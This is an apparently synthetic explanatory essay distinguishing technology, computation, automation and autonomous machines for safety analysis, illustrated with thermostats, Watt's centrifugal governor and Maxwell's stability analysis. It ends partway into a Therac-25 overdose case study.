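# Technology, Computation, Automation and Autonomous Machines: Four Concepts for Safety Analysis

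## What the four terms mean and how they depend on one another

Technology, computation, automation and autonomous machines are four overlapping concepts that engineers, lawyers and philosophers use to describe what machines are and how much they do without people. Technology, the broadest, is any means that people make or organise to serve a purpose, from a hammer to a power grid. Computation is the transformation of states or symbols by a rule that different physical materials could carry out. Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person did or could do, without a person acting each time. An autonomous machine selects among courses of action towards a goal, based on its own assessment of the situation, without a person choosing each time.

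People use the four terms interchangeably partly because some machines, such as driverless taxis, fall under all of them, whereas a hammer is only technology. The differences matter in safety analysis, the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that prevent or limit harm. A measure that catches a faulty calculation does little about an operator who has stopped watching, and a machine that calculates correctly but chooses a bad course of action is a third kind of problem.

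### One thermostat in three versions

The oldest common type of household thermostat contains a bimetal strip, made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. As the room heats up, the strip bends until it opens an electrical contact, which stops the heating. When the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the contact, and the heating starts again. In a digital thermostat, a sensor converts the temperature into a number, and a small processor compares that number with the user's setting and switches the boiler on or off. A learning thermostat also logs when people turn the heating up or down, derives a schedule from the log, and starts the boiler before anyone wakes.

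All three are technology, and they all automate tending the fire, which a person once had to do. The digital version clearly computes, but whether the bimetal strip does too depends on how broadly computation is defined.

The literature disagrees about whether even a simple thermostat is autonomous. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper on the architecture of such machines, classes a thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because an explicit controller serves a fixed set of goals. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) credit the same device with an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness at its one small task, at least while it stays calibrated and isn't installed somewhere unsuitable, such as outdoors in Antarctica.

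The word "autonomous" fits the learning thermostat better, because it chooses a starting time and a temperature using its own record of the house, and nobody approves each choice. People still set the goal, which is to keep the house warm for little money, and the range of temperatures the thermostat may use. If it "learns" only by averaging last month's settings and replaying them, it follows a fixed rule with more inputs, and the word fits less well.

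### Technology and computation

Most definitions of technology are based on purpose. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur defined a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, including methods and processes as well as devices. A stone on a beach becomes a technology in this sense when someone chips it to an edge.

Defining technology broadly is useful because it keeps people and organisations within the analysis. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) distinguishes computational artefacts from AI systems, which consist of those artefacts together with human actors and institutional arrangements. The human actors include the people who decide to launch a system and those who monitor and maintain it. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) explains that large autonomous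 ships normally need supervision from a control centre ashore, and that they depend on communications, external position references and often automated mooring or charging. The ship would be nearly useless without this support, so an analysis of only the hull and its software would leave out part of the technology.

The word *computer* once meant a person who did calculations. In his 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*, Alan Turing based his analysis of calculation on a clerk working with a pencil and squared paper. At each step, the symbols in view and the clerk's current "state of mind" determine what to write, where to look next and which state follows. The procedure requires no insight, so a machine with a finite table of such instructions can carry it out too.

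In *Physical Computation* (2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate something according to a rule, and if that rule depends only on differences between the thing's parts, whatever its material. Long division passes this test because it can be done with brass wheels, relays, transistors or pencil marks. Digestion fails because it depends on the chemistry of food and could not be done with voltages instead. The bimetal strip is a borderline case. Its behaviour can be written as a rule (closed below 19 degrees, open above) that other materials could follow. But its function is to respond to heat and break a circuit, and it does so through the effect of heat on its two metals, so it does not obviously compute on Piccinini's test.

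A rule of this kind can exist apart from any machine. Johnson and Verdicchio note that an algorithm may be just a block diagram on paper, whereas a program has to be in a computer to operate. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) explains that engineers who know a domain well can write down a procedure and then either program it into a machine or train operators to follow it. The paper describes training operators this way as the "automation of people". Both approaches work in the situations that the procedure's writers foresaw and become unstable outside them, so the rigidity comes from the procedure and not from the person or machine that carries it out.

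### Automation

In a much-cited 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined automation as a machine performing a function that a human previously performed. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) quotes the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* definition, which also covers tasks that humans once performed but adds tasks that would otherwise be impossible. Janssen and colleagues note that automation under this definition does not require a computer processor.

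When automation is identified by comparison with past human work, people stop noticing it once they have grown used to it. In the 1970s and 1980s, roughly 25 papers in the journal that Janssen and colleagues reviewed dealt with automated psychological tests. Hardly anyone would now give an online questionnaire as an example of automation, though it still does what an examiner used to do. Familiar cases matter as much to a safety analyst as new ones, which is a reason to define automation by what a person did *or could do*, regardless of novelty.

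The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical technology, defines "automatic" in terms of the machine. Rødseth and colleagues adapt its vocabulary and describe equipment as automatic if, under specified conditions, it can function without human intervention. They added "can" because even a highly automated system may require human attention, and because the people in charge often judge for themselves how much attention to give. The phrase "under specified conditions" limits the claim that a machine runs by itself to a list of circumstances that someone has to write.

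Automation also includes processing information and making decisions. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) repeats a standard division of the functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A smoke alarm automates the first two and leaves the other two to the people in the building.

### Four accounts of machine autonomy

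*Autonomy* comes from the Greek words for self and law, and the term was used for people and states long before it was used for machines. Engineers and standards bodies have given it at least four technical meanings, and a device can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another.

The least demanding definition of autonomy requires only that the machine work without people. ISO 8373, the international vocabulary for robotics, defines an autonomous robot as one that performs its intended tasks based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. Rødseth and colleagues propose a similar definition for ships, in which a process is autonomous if it has been designed and verified to run under automatic control, in certain conditions, without human help. They defend this weak definition on practical grounds. Stronger definitions require learning or perception, so someone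 must say exactly where an adaptive controller with a sensor ends and "real" autonomy begins. The weak definition also captures what is new for a regulator, who has to approve a control function that nobody attends for minutes or hours.

A definition of autonomy that requires only "no human intervention" is too broad. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. It needs no human intervention while it runs, but calling it autonomous makes the word meaningless. (The ISO 8373 definition also mentions sensing, so it would exclude this program.) War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man*, an essay on military autonomy, similarly objects that a naive observer would say the many small scripts people leave running on the internet are autonomous merely because nobody interferes with them.

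The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gives a narrower account, requiring that an autonomous system be able to compose and select among courses of action independently to reach its goals. Johnson and Verdicchio provide a way to test for something like this by asking when the course of action is settled. For the prime-number printer, the programmer settles every step when writing the code. They contrast this with a software agent that connects to a server and buys shares in the best company. The programmer has fully coded the criteria, but what the agent buys depends on data that arrive while it runs.

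Suppose two companies tie. One version of the agent messages its user and waits for a choice. Another breaks the tie by alphabetical order, the age of the company or a random number. The first version is less autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore treat autonomy as a matter of degree. It increases as a machine needs less intervention and gains a wider scope of action. If a timer that waters a garden has a humidity sensor, its owner no longer needs to switch it off after rain. With wheels, it could tend every garden in the street. Johnson and Verdicchio's test is lenient enough that even the digital thermostat passes it in a small way, because the pattern of heating depends on temperatures that nobody knew when the code was written. The Defense Science Board's wording excludes the thermostat more firmly, because a device that can only switch on or off has very little to select among.

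Under the strictest definition, a machine is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain of use. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for artificial intelligence, defines autonomy this way and adds that the change must occur without external intervention, control or oversight. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Michael Luck and his co-authors, who similarly wanted to define autonomy by the ability to generate one's own goals. Lyons and colleagues make part of the same distinction when they write that automation may have considerable freedom in how it executes a task but lacks the authority to decide in which contexts it operates.

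Very few machines would qualify as autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which people give a system an end goal and some constraints and leave it to develop the means. A driverless taxi selects lanes, speeds and gaps in traffic, but it goes where its passenger asks. It does not meet the standard because it never changes its own purpose.

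Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, takes the demand further. He imagines a car factory that runs without people except that someone must press a button to begin each cycle. One day the robots find a part missing, and instead of halting they build a substitute from other parts and finish a car that departs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the machines decided to adapt. He argues that they executed a program that provided for adaptation from the start, and that they could not have refused to start when someone pressed the button. He wants responsibility to stay with people, and his argument has some force there. But it is too blunt for classifying machines, because it puts the factory that improvises in the same class as one that would have stopped, and anyone who has to certify the brakes on those cars needs to tell the two apart.

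Bradshaw and colleagues reject the idea that autonomy is a single property. They point out that the word has two senses in everyday speech. *Self-sufficiency* is the capability to take care of oneself, as when a person can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as when a region governs itself. A machine can have one without the other. NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' capabilities for autonomous action because failure would have cost so much, and a sizeable team of engineers managed the rovers closely from Earth. The rovers therefore had considerable self-sufficiency but little self-directedness, which Bradshaw and colleagues describe as under-reliance. They describe the opposite error, leaving a machine to act freely in a situation beyond its abilities, as over-trust.

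In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), the human-factors psychologist Peter Hancock described more and more independent systems emerging within a general wave of automation. He distinguished them by their increasingly slight and remote interaction with any human controller, and for that reason he called for building limits into them.

The selection account of autonomy is the most useful for safety analysis. Defining autonomy as working without people would include conveyors and machines that print prime numbers, while requiring a machine to change its own goal would exclude every driverless taxi. The selection account covers machines whose particular actions nobody decided beforehand, so an analyst cannot list those actions by reading the program. It is compatible with the two dimensions that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, which measure how well a machine selects its actions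 and how freely it is allowed to do so.

### What implies what

With the definitions in place, most of the relations between the terms follow, and single examples are enough to break the implications that fail.

| Example | Technology | Computation | Automation | Autonomous machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clerk who works out a sum by hand | Only in the pencil, paper and method | Yes | No | No |
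| Bimetal thermostat | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Machine tool that repeats a fixed program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An autonomous machine is always a technology, because people make machines for a purpose. It also always automates something, since it carries out a function without a person acting each time. Rødseth and colleagues likewise state that autonomy requires automation. A strict reading of Parasuraman and Riley's definition of automation would exclude a machine that does something no person ever did or could do, but the *Britannica* definition includes tasks that would otherwise be impossible.

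These dependencies do not hold in reverse. The hammer is a technology that neither computes nor automates, because its user supplies every blow. The clerk computes in exactly Turing's sense, but no machine has taken over any of the work. The clerk's sum involves technology only if long division counts as a means that people made, as it would for Arthur. If brains compute by nature, as some philosophers and neuroscientists hold, then much computation has nothing to do with technology.

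Automation without computation is common and easy to overlook. The classic example is the centrifugal governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. A diagram in *Should we automate* (2017), a talk from the Institute for Manufacturing (IfM) at Cambridge, separates automated mechanical operations, such as conveyors and escalators, from computer-based automation, such as robotics. It distinguishes both from computer support for work that people still do by hand, such as guidance for an operator.

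The machine tool shows that automation and computation together do not make a machine autonomous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, gives computer-controlled machine tools and welding robots as examples of classical automation. The welding robot shows that feedback alone does not amount to selection. Nobody prescribes its exact motor commands, because welding to the required precision takes continuous feedback from sensors. But the robot has nothing to decide, because engineers have designed the factory around it so that the foreseeable variations already have a response.

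It is harder to judge whether an autonomous machine must compute, although in present practice it must. For example, drones like the small one Gammelli and colleagues describe are always built with processors. In that drone, one component processes camera frames about 30 times a second, another updates a three-dimensional map twice a second, a planner produces new trajectories about 10 times a second, and a flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second.

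Whether an autonomous machine must compute as a matter of logic is a separate question, because the definition of an autonomous machine does not mention computation. Someone who thinks it must can argue that selecting among courses of action requires internal states that stand for the alternatives, and a rule for comparing them. On this argument, the states could do the same job in another material, so selection involves computation in Piccinini's sense. But a machine might steer itself through its physical dynamics alone, with nothing inside it that represents an alternative. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises", each with two valves, a light sensor and a touch contact. They crept towards moderate light, turned away from strong light and worked their way around obstacles. The example does not settle the question, because it is open to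 argument whether a tortoise selected anything and whether its circuit computed. Counting every lawful change of state as computation would make all autonomous machines compute by definition, but it would also make the bimetal strip and the weather into computers.

An analyst can assume that every autonomous machine now in service has the hazards of software, because engineers currently use software to build such machines. This is a matter of practice, since autonomy does not logically require software. The analyst cannot infer that a machine makes choices just because it contains software.

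### Where automation ends and autonomy begins

Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a subset of automation technologies, distinguished by its emphasis on active decision making. Many authors describe automation as a scale of levels, and *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that many of them see autonomy as the highest level. The best-known scale is Thomas Sheridan's, which *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reproduces. Its ten levels range from a computer that offers no assistance to one that selects and executes the task and then decides whether to tell the human.

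Others hold that autonomy differs in kind from automation. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) says that most of what people meet in their cars, homes and factories "is automation; it is not autonomy". It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can act intelligently in uncertain and unanticipated surroundings, which makes an aircraft's autopilot automation. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) denies that the two differ by level of automation. It says the difference is whether the technology has some human-like cognitive ability, and so classes lifts and washing machines as automation, and autonomous vehicles and smart speakers as autonomous. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules with deterministic outcomes and typically does not use AI, from autonomy, which is AI-driven independence.

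AI and indeterminacy are both problematic criteria for autonomy. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the practitioners consulted were content to count rule-based systems as autonomous if they handled their tasks intelligently. Systems that seem indeterminate often turn out not to be. As *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Tactical Autonomy* acknowledges, a system can respond differently to the same surroundings and still be deterministic once its internal state is taken into account. For example, if the share-buying agent breaks ties with an ordinary random-number generator, its choice follows from a mathematical function and a reading of the computer's clock, down to the millisecond. Without that reading, even its designers lack the information about the machine that they need to predict the choice.

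This suggests the view that autonomy depends on the observer. Lyons and colleagues argue that because machines are deterministic, the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". Their example is a pilot who readily trusts an advanced autopilot but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone as wingman. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does and has to trust that the drone will help when needed. The UK Ministry of Defence took a similar position in 2018, when it described the assessment of autonomy as subjective and contextual. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes the ministry but disagrees. It accepts that the line is blurred but rejects subjectivity as the cause, because computer scientists who study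 software agents understand the difference fairly clearly.

The first two positions conflict less than they appear to. One can hold both that every autonomous machine automates and that no amount of additional automation makes a machine autonomous, because a subset can differ in kind from the rest of its set, as squares do from other rectangles. The observer view conflates how well a given person can predict a machine with whether the machine's course of action was settled before it started. Only the first depends on the person, and an engineer can look for the answer to the second in the code and the design records.

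Much of the disagreement over whether a machine is autonomous seems to arise because observers choose different levels of detail when they describe it. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the flight controller tracks whatever trajectory it receives, while the planner composes new trajectories around moving obstacles. Two people asked whether the drone is autonomous may therefore be thinking of different components. A Defense Science Board task force, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, observed that a mission consists of changing functions, many of which run at the same time, and that each can have its own division of work between human and computer. The answer varies much less when the question is about a single function.

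### Capability, authority and human oversight

Even if a machine is known to be autonomous, three things that matter a great deal for safety remain unknown. *Capability* is what the machine can do. *Authority* is what it may do without a person's consent. Its technical access may well be wider than its authority, as when a program has a password to records it has no permission to change. *Human oversight* is people's real ability to notice what a machine does, understand it, and stop or correct it in time.

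The Mars rovers had the capability but very little authority. Over-trust is the reverse: people give a machine more authority than its capability justifies, which is usually worse for safety. Bradshaw and colleagues add that only people decide how much authority to delegate and answer for the consequences. Neither capability nor authority follows from any of the four terms. A machine tool with no autonomy can sever a hand, while the learning thermostat has a little autonomy and can do hardly anything.

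Oversight takes more than the presence of a person. *AI guardrails for human use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), says that people need to know when to trust a system's outputs, understand its capabilities and deficiencies, and be able to override it. Capable machines can make oversight harder. Automation tends to turn an operator into a supervisor, and Lyons and colleagues cite decades of research in which monitoring the machine added considerable complexity to the job. Bradshaw and colleagues, who include David Woods, use his phrase "strong silent automation" for capable machines that give people no usable sign of what they are doing or will do next.

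Time is the part of oversight that lends itself best to calculation. Rødseth and colleagues define two quantities for a ship in a given situation. The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest that the operator will need to reach the controls, grasp the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest period for which the automation can keep the process safe by itself. Operation without an attentive operator is safe only if

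*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>.

They give rough figures of 20 minutes for a crew that has to be woken and mustered, and one minute for a crew that is awake but busy with something else. If the automation can guarantee five minutes of safe operation, only the awake crew is adequate, although the ship, software and sea are the same in both cases. The inequality also reveals a middle case, in which the automation can hold control for a while but cannot calculate for how long. It therefore cannot warn anyone in good time, and the operator has to judge alone whether it is safe to leave the bridge.

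In other settings the inequality cannot hold. *Agency in Humans and AI* points out that a driverless vehicle must sometimes avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult a human controller. People can decide beforehand where and when the vehicle may drive, and they can study afterwards what it did, but they have no useful oversight at the moment it swerves, even if someone is formally assigned to supervise it.

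A safety analysis applies these concepts to particular functions. It starts from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm, and works back to their causes. It then looks for the safety functions, the parts of the system meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* gives the example of a "critic", which validates or approves automated decisions. The critic can be technical, such as a second safety instrument on a critical control, in line with the functional-safety standard IEC 61508.

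The analysis must also specify the operating conditions in which the system is designed to work. For road vehicles, these are called the "operational design domain". Rødseth and colleagues find this concept incomplete for ships because it omits how responsibilities are divided between people and the automation. They propose an "operational envelope" that includes both the conditions and the division of responsibilities, so a change in who is on watch counts as a change in operating conditions, as a storm would.

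The three thermostats have the same main hazards, a boiler that never stops and a house cold enough to freeze the pipes or harm the people in it, but the causes differ. In the bimetal thermostat, the contacts can weld shut. In the digital one, a sensor can send a wrong reading, or the program can mishandle temperatures below zero. The learning thermostat can work as its designers intended and still take a quiet week as a sign that the house is empty, letting the rooms cool around someone who is ill in bed. In all three versions, a boiler cut-out that trips at a set temperature is a safety function against overheating, but it does not protect the person in the cold bedroom. That person needs a minimum temperature that the thermostat cannot override and a control within reach of the bed.

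## The centrifugal governor: automation without computation

The centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to his steam engine in 1788, adjusts the steam supply continuously, whereas a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. The governor uses only moving metal parts. Watt adapted it from a mechanism that millers already used in windmills. Mill engines needed it because connecting another machine increased the load and slowed the engine, while disconnecting one sped it up. A person could correct for this by hand at the steam valve, so the governor automates a human task.

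### How the governor works

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, a 1998 paper about theories of the mind, separates the flywheel, the spindle with its arms, and the valve, because each works on a different physical principle. They act on one another in a loop:

1. Steam drives the engine, which turns a heavy flywheel. The flywheel turns an upright spindle at a proportional speed.
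2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards.
3. As the arms rise, a linkage of rods partly closes the throttle, the valve that admits steam.
4. With less steam the engine slows, so the balls sink and the throttle opens again.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's museum exhibit *Centrifugal Governor*, visitors turn a handle that takes the place of the engine. If they suddenly turn it faster, the balls move outwards and the throttle partly closes.

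No part of the governor stores the desired speed as a number. The speed the engine settles at depends on factors such as the length of the arms and the adjustment of the rods.

### Why the engine settles below its set speed

Suppose an engine should run at 60 revolutions per minute. At that speed the steam supplies a torque, or turning force, of 1,000 newton metres, which matches the load. For each revolution per minute below 60, the balls sink far enough to add 100 newton metres. Connecting another machine then raises the load to 1,300 newton metres.

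| Speed (rev/min) | Torque from steam (N m) | Load (N m) | Shortfall (N m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 59 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 200 |
| 58 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 100 |
| 57 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |

The engine stops slowing at 57. It can't climb back to 60, because the balls would then return to their old height and the throttle to its old opening, which supplies only 1,000 newton metres. The throttle admits the extra steam only while the engine runs below 60. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error.

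In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, gave the general formula for the final speed:

speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*

Here *V* is the set speed, *P* the driving force at that speed, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the correction. In the example, the engine's speed is 60 + (1,000 − 1,300)/100 = 57. Tripling *F* to 300 raises the speed to 59, but no finite value of *F* removes the error.

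Maxwell, following the engineer C. W. Siemens, called devices with this limitation "moderators", including Watt's. He reserved "governor" for a machine with an additional moving part that keeps changing the resistance or the driving force as long as the speed is wrong. If the example engine had such a part, the throttle would still be opening at 57 and at 59, and would stop only at 60. In the Clerk Maxwell Foundation's modern terms, a governor's correction includes the integral of the speed error, its running total over time. In the simplest case that Maxwell calculated, the engine also makes up the turns it lost while running slow.

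### Hunting and Maxwell's analysis of stability

A governor that corrects too strongly can make the engine's speed swing continually above and below its average, which engineers call hunting. CodeCogs' reference page *engine governors* attributes hunting to a governor that is too sensitive and so overcompensates.

Hunting comes from delay. When the load drops and the engine speeds up, the balls' inertia delays their rise and then carries them too far. The throttle is still not open enough when the speed falls back through 60, so the engine continues to slow. The balls then sink too far and open the throttle too wide. The engine settles down if each swing is smaller than the last, but if each is larger, the speed surges and drops more and more violently until the balls reach the limits of their travel.

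This was dangerous because a flywheel that spins fast enough will burst. By the time of Maxwell's paper, an estimated 75,000 governors were in use in Britain, and hunting was a common complaint.

Maxwell treated the motion of a machine as steady rotation plus a small disturbance, which may have several components. Each component can grow steadily, die away steadily, or oscillate with growing or shrinking swings. With a good governor, every component dies away. An oscillating component has the form *e*<sup>*at*</sup> cos(*bt*), where *t* is time, so it shrinks if *a* is negative and grows if *a* is positive. An engineer can therefore tell whether a governor is stable by solving an equation for *a*, without observing the engine.

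Inventors, Maxwell observed, naturally attended to the way a machine was designed to act and overlooked the oscillations. He described a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments, with adjustments that altered its governing power. As the adjustments made the regulation more and more rapid, the governor eventually broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. For this governor Maxwell found an exact condition of stability:

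(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

*M* is the inertia of the machine and *B* that of the governor's movable part. *F* is the force produced by each unit of excess speed, and *G* is the braking that the movable part applies for each unit it moves. *Y* is the viscous resistance to that part's movement, from oil for example. Suppose *F*/*M* and *B* both equal 1. If *Y* is also 1, the governor is stable only while *G* is below 2. Doubling the resistance triples this limit to 6. To prevent instability, Maxwell proposed hanging a weight from the movable part in a thick liquid, unless the oil in the bearings already gave enough resistance.

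By the same inequality, good maintenance could make a safe machine dangerous. If a mechanic thins the oil, *Y* falls, and a governor that was stable may begin to hunt even though every part is in better condition than before. An analyst who inspected each part separately would find nothing wrong, because the hazard comes from how strongly and quickly the parts act on each other.

Maxwell derived his exact stability conditions for Jenkin's governor and for a type that William Thomson and Léon Foucault had built, but he did not analyse Watt's. Ivan Vyshnegradsky, a professor in St Petersburg, published a similar result for Watt's governor and its engine in 1877. For a more complicated governor that combined Thomson's brake with Jenkin's, Maxwell found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. He added that people had already built and used this governor. They were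 relying on trial and experience, since the best available theory could not guarantee that it would be stable. The mathematician Edward Routh supplied the general condition within a decade.

### An imagined governor that calculates

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor as an example of a device that performs a control task without the calculation the task seems to require. He was responding to the many people who thought that cognition had to be computation because they could not imagine what else it might be.

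For comparison, he imagined a computational governor. In the version Bechtel quotes, the governor measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they match, it measures again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure the engine needs, calculates how far to move the throttle, moves it and starts over.

A computational governor works in separate steps and repeats them in a cycle. Its parts have distinct jobs and pass along numbers that stand for speed and pressure. Van Gelder held that these properties tend to occur together and that Watt's governor has none of them. The angle of its arms affects the engine's speed at every moment while the speed affects the angle, so measuring and adjusting are not separate steps.

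The imagined device would eliminate the shortfall in the worked example, since it keeps moving the throttle until the speeds match. Maxwell's true governors did the same with wheels and weights, so this advantage does not depend on computation.

The two designs fail differently. The centrifugal governor has several failure modes that the computational one lacks:

- Gravity pulls the balls down, so on a tilting floor, such as a ship's deck, they can hang at the wrong height for the speed.
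- Dirt or wear in the hinges can hold the arms still while the speed changes.
- The balls have to supply the force that moves the throttle, so a stiff valve can hold them away from their proper height. The computational governor can use a separate motor.

The computational governor has failure modes of its own:

- A mistake in the formula can send the throttle to the wrong position every time, even if every component works. This is a software failure.
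- A faulty pressure gauge can spoil the calculation. The centrifugal governor never uses the pressure.
- If the load disappears just after a measurement, the device does nothing until its next cycle.
- If the processor stops, the throttle stays wherever it was, while the load continues to change.

Both governors can hunt, repeatedly overshooting and undershooting the set speed, and both can fail to measure the speed correctly. If the drive to Watt's spindle breaks, the balls drop, the throttle opens wide and the engine races. A speed sensor that fails and reads zero would have the same effect on the computational governor, unless its programmer had included a check to reject readings that show the flywheel stopping instantly. Watt's governor would need an extra mechanical part to close the valve when the drive breaks.

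### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Bechtel argues that Watt's governor uses representations. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about it for something that uses that information. The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the flywheel's speed for the throttle valve. The speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form the valve linkage could use.

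Van Gelder had anticipated such a reply and gave several reasons for rejecting it. He pointed out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel answers that they rely on it without using the word, since anyone explaining the device to a puzzled listener would begin by showing how the arms register the speed. Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why his definition also requires a user.

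Van Gelder then denied that arm angle even properly correlates with engine speed, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel accepts the lag but thinks it harmless, since a representation can be late or partly wrong. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it.

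Bechtel's argument is stronger, at least for the modest kind of representation he has in mind. His description also makes hunting easier to understand, because it treats the throttle as responding to an outdated indication of the speed. A broken spindle drive also produces a misleading indication: the arms hang as if the engine had stopped, and the valve opens. An analyst can look for such indications in any control system, with or without software.

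If the arm angle represents the speed, van Gelder can no longer use the governor as an example of control without representation, but it is still an example of control without step-by-step calculation. Whether the governor then counts as a computer depends on how computation and representation are related, which philosophers dispute. Dewhurst notes several recent attempts to define computation without referring to representation. On Piccinini's test, the governor is a borderline case, like the bimetal strip, even if its arms represent the speed.

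Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices such as the governor. He proposes comparing the mind instead with analog computers, particularly the MONIAC, a hydraulic machine in which flows of water represent flows of money. The water moves continuously and its flows affect one another, as the parts of Watt's governor do, yet the MONIAC computes. Smooth, continuous motion is therefore weak evidence that a device does not compute. The governor's failure modes are the same whether or not it computes, since the balls would hang too low on a broken drive in either case.

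### Judgement replaced by a shape

A person at the throttle would have to watch the engine, judge whether it was running fast or slow, and decide how far to turn the valve. The governor holds the speed without any of that judgement. Katja Grace (2020) gives similar household examples in *Automated intelligence is not AI*. Someone toasting bread at a fire keeps checking it and adjusting its distance from the heat. A toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a suitable time.

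People clean ovens by identifying different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove them, whereas a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but a rabbit-shaped mould makes both unnecessary. Grace doubts that anyone would call the mould artificial intelligence.

Grace's explanation is partly economic. People can apply their flexible intelligence to almost any problem, so they use it first. When the same problem comes up often enough, it becomes worth building an inflexible tool that fits it. People use their intelligence to design the tool, which can then work without it.

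But the fit holds only under the conditions the designer had in mind. A toaster heats an already brown slice as much as a fresh one. Grace also describes an orange juice dispenser whose button a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions, all of them under the tap. The button replaces a person's judgement about where the glass is, but it does not check whether the glass is already full.

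## The Therac-25: a safety function moved from hardware to software

Designers of dangerous machines also use physical parts in place of human judgement. A hardware interlock is a device that physically blocks an unsafe state, such as a switch that cuts a machine's power whenever its guard is open. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put on the market in late 1982, lacked several interlocks that earlier machines had. AECL relied on its software to make the same checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. No official body investigated the whole series of accidents, so Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed it in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

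### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam and treated tumours in two modes. In electron mode, used for tumours near the surface, magnets swept the beam from side to side to spread it to a safe concentration before the electrons entered the body. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener made the X-rays uniform.

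The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did. That current gave the patient an ordinary dose when the target and flattener were in the beam's path, but without them it delivered a concentrated electron beam that could kill.

A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. The turntable also had a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The machine was never supposed to fire in that position. The main hazard was therefore a mismatch between the strength of the beam and the position of the turntable.

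AECL had built the older Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. The Therac-20 offered the same two modes and had a computer, but its designers had added the computer to a machine that clinics already used without one. Regardless of what the program did, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against other unsafe settings.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start. The program moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches, and determined whether the beam could start. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) attributes the missing hardware interlocks to their cost. Leveson and Turner also mention cost, but add that companies were coming to trust software more than hardware.

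### Six overdoses

At the time, doctors measured absorbed radiation in rads. A single treatment was typically about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half the people who received it. The doses below are estimates, because the clinics that later simulated the faults got widely varying results.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
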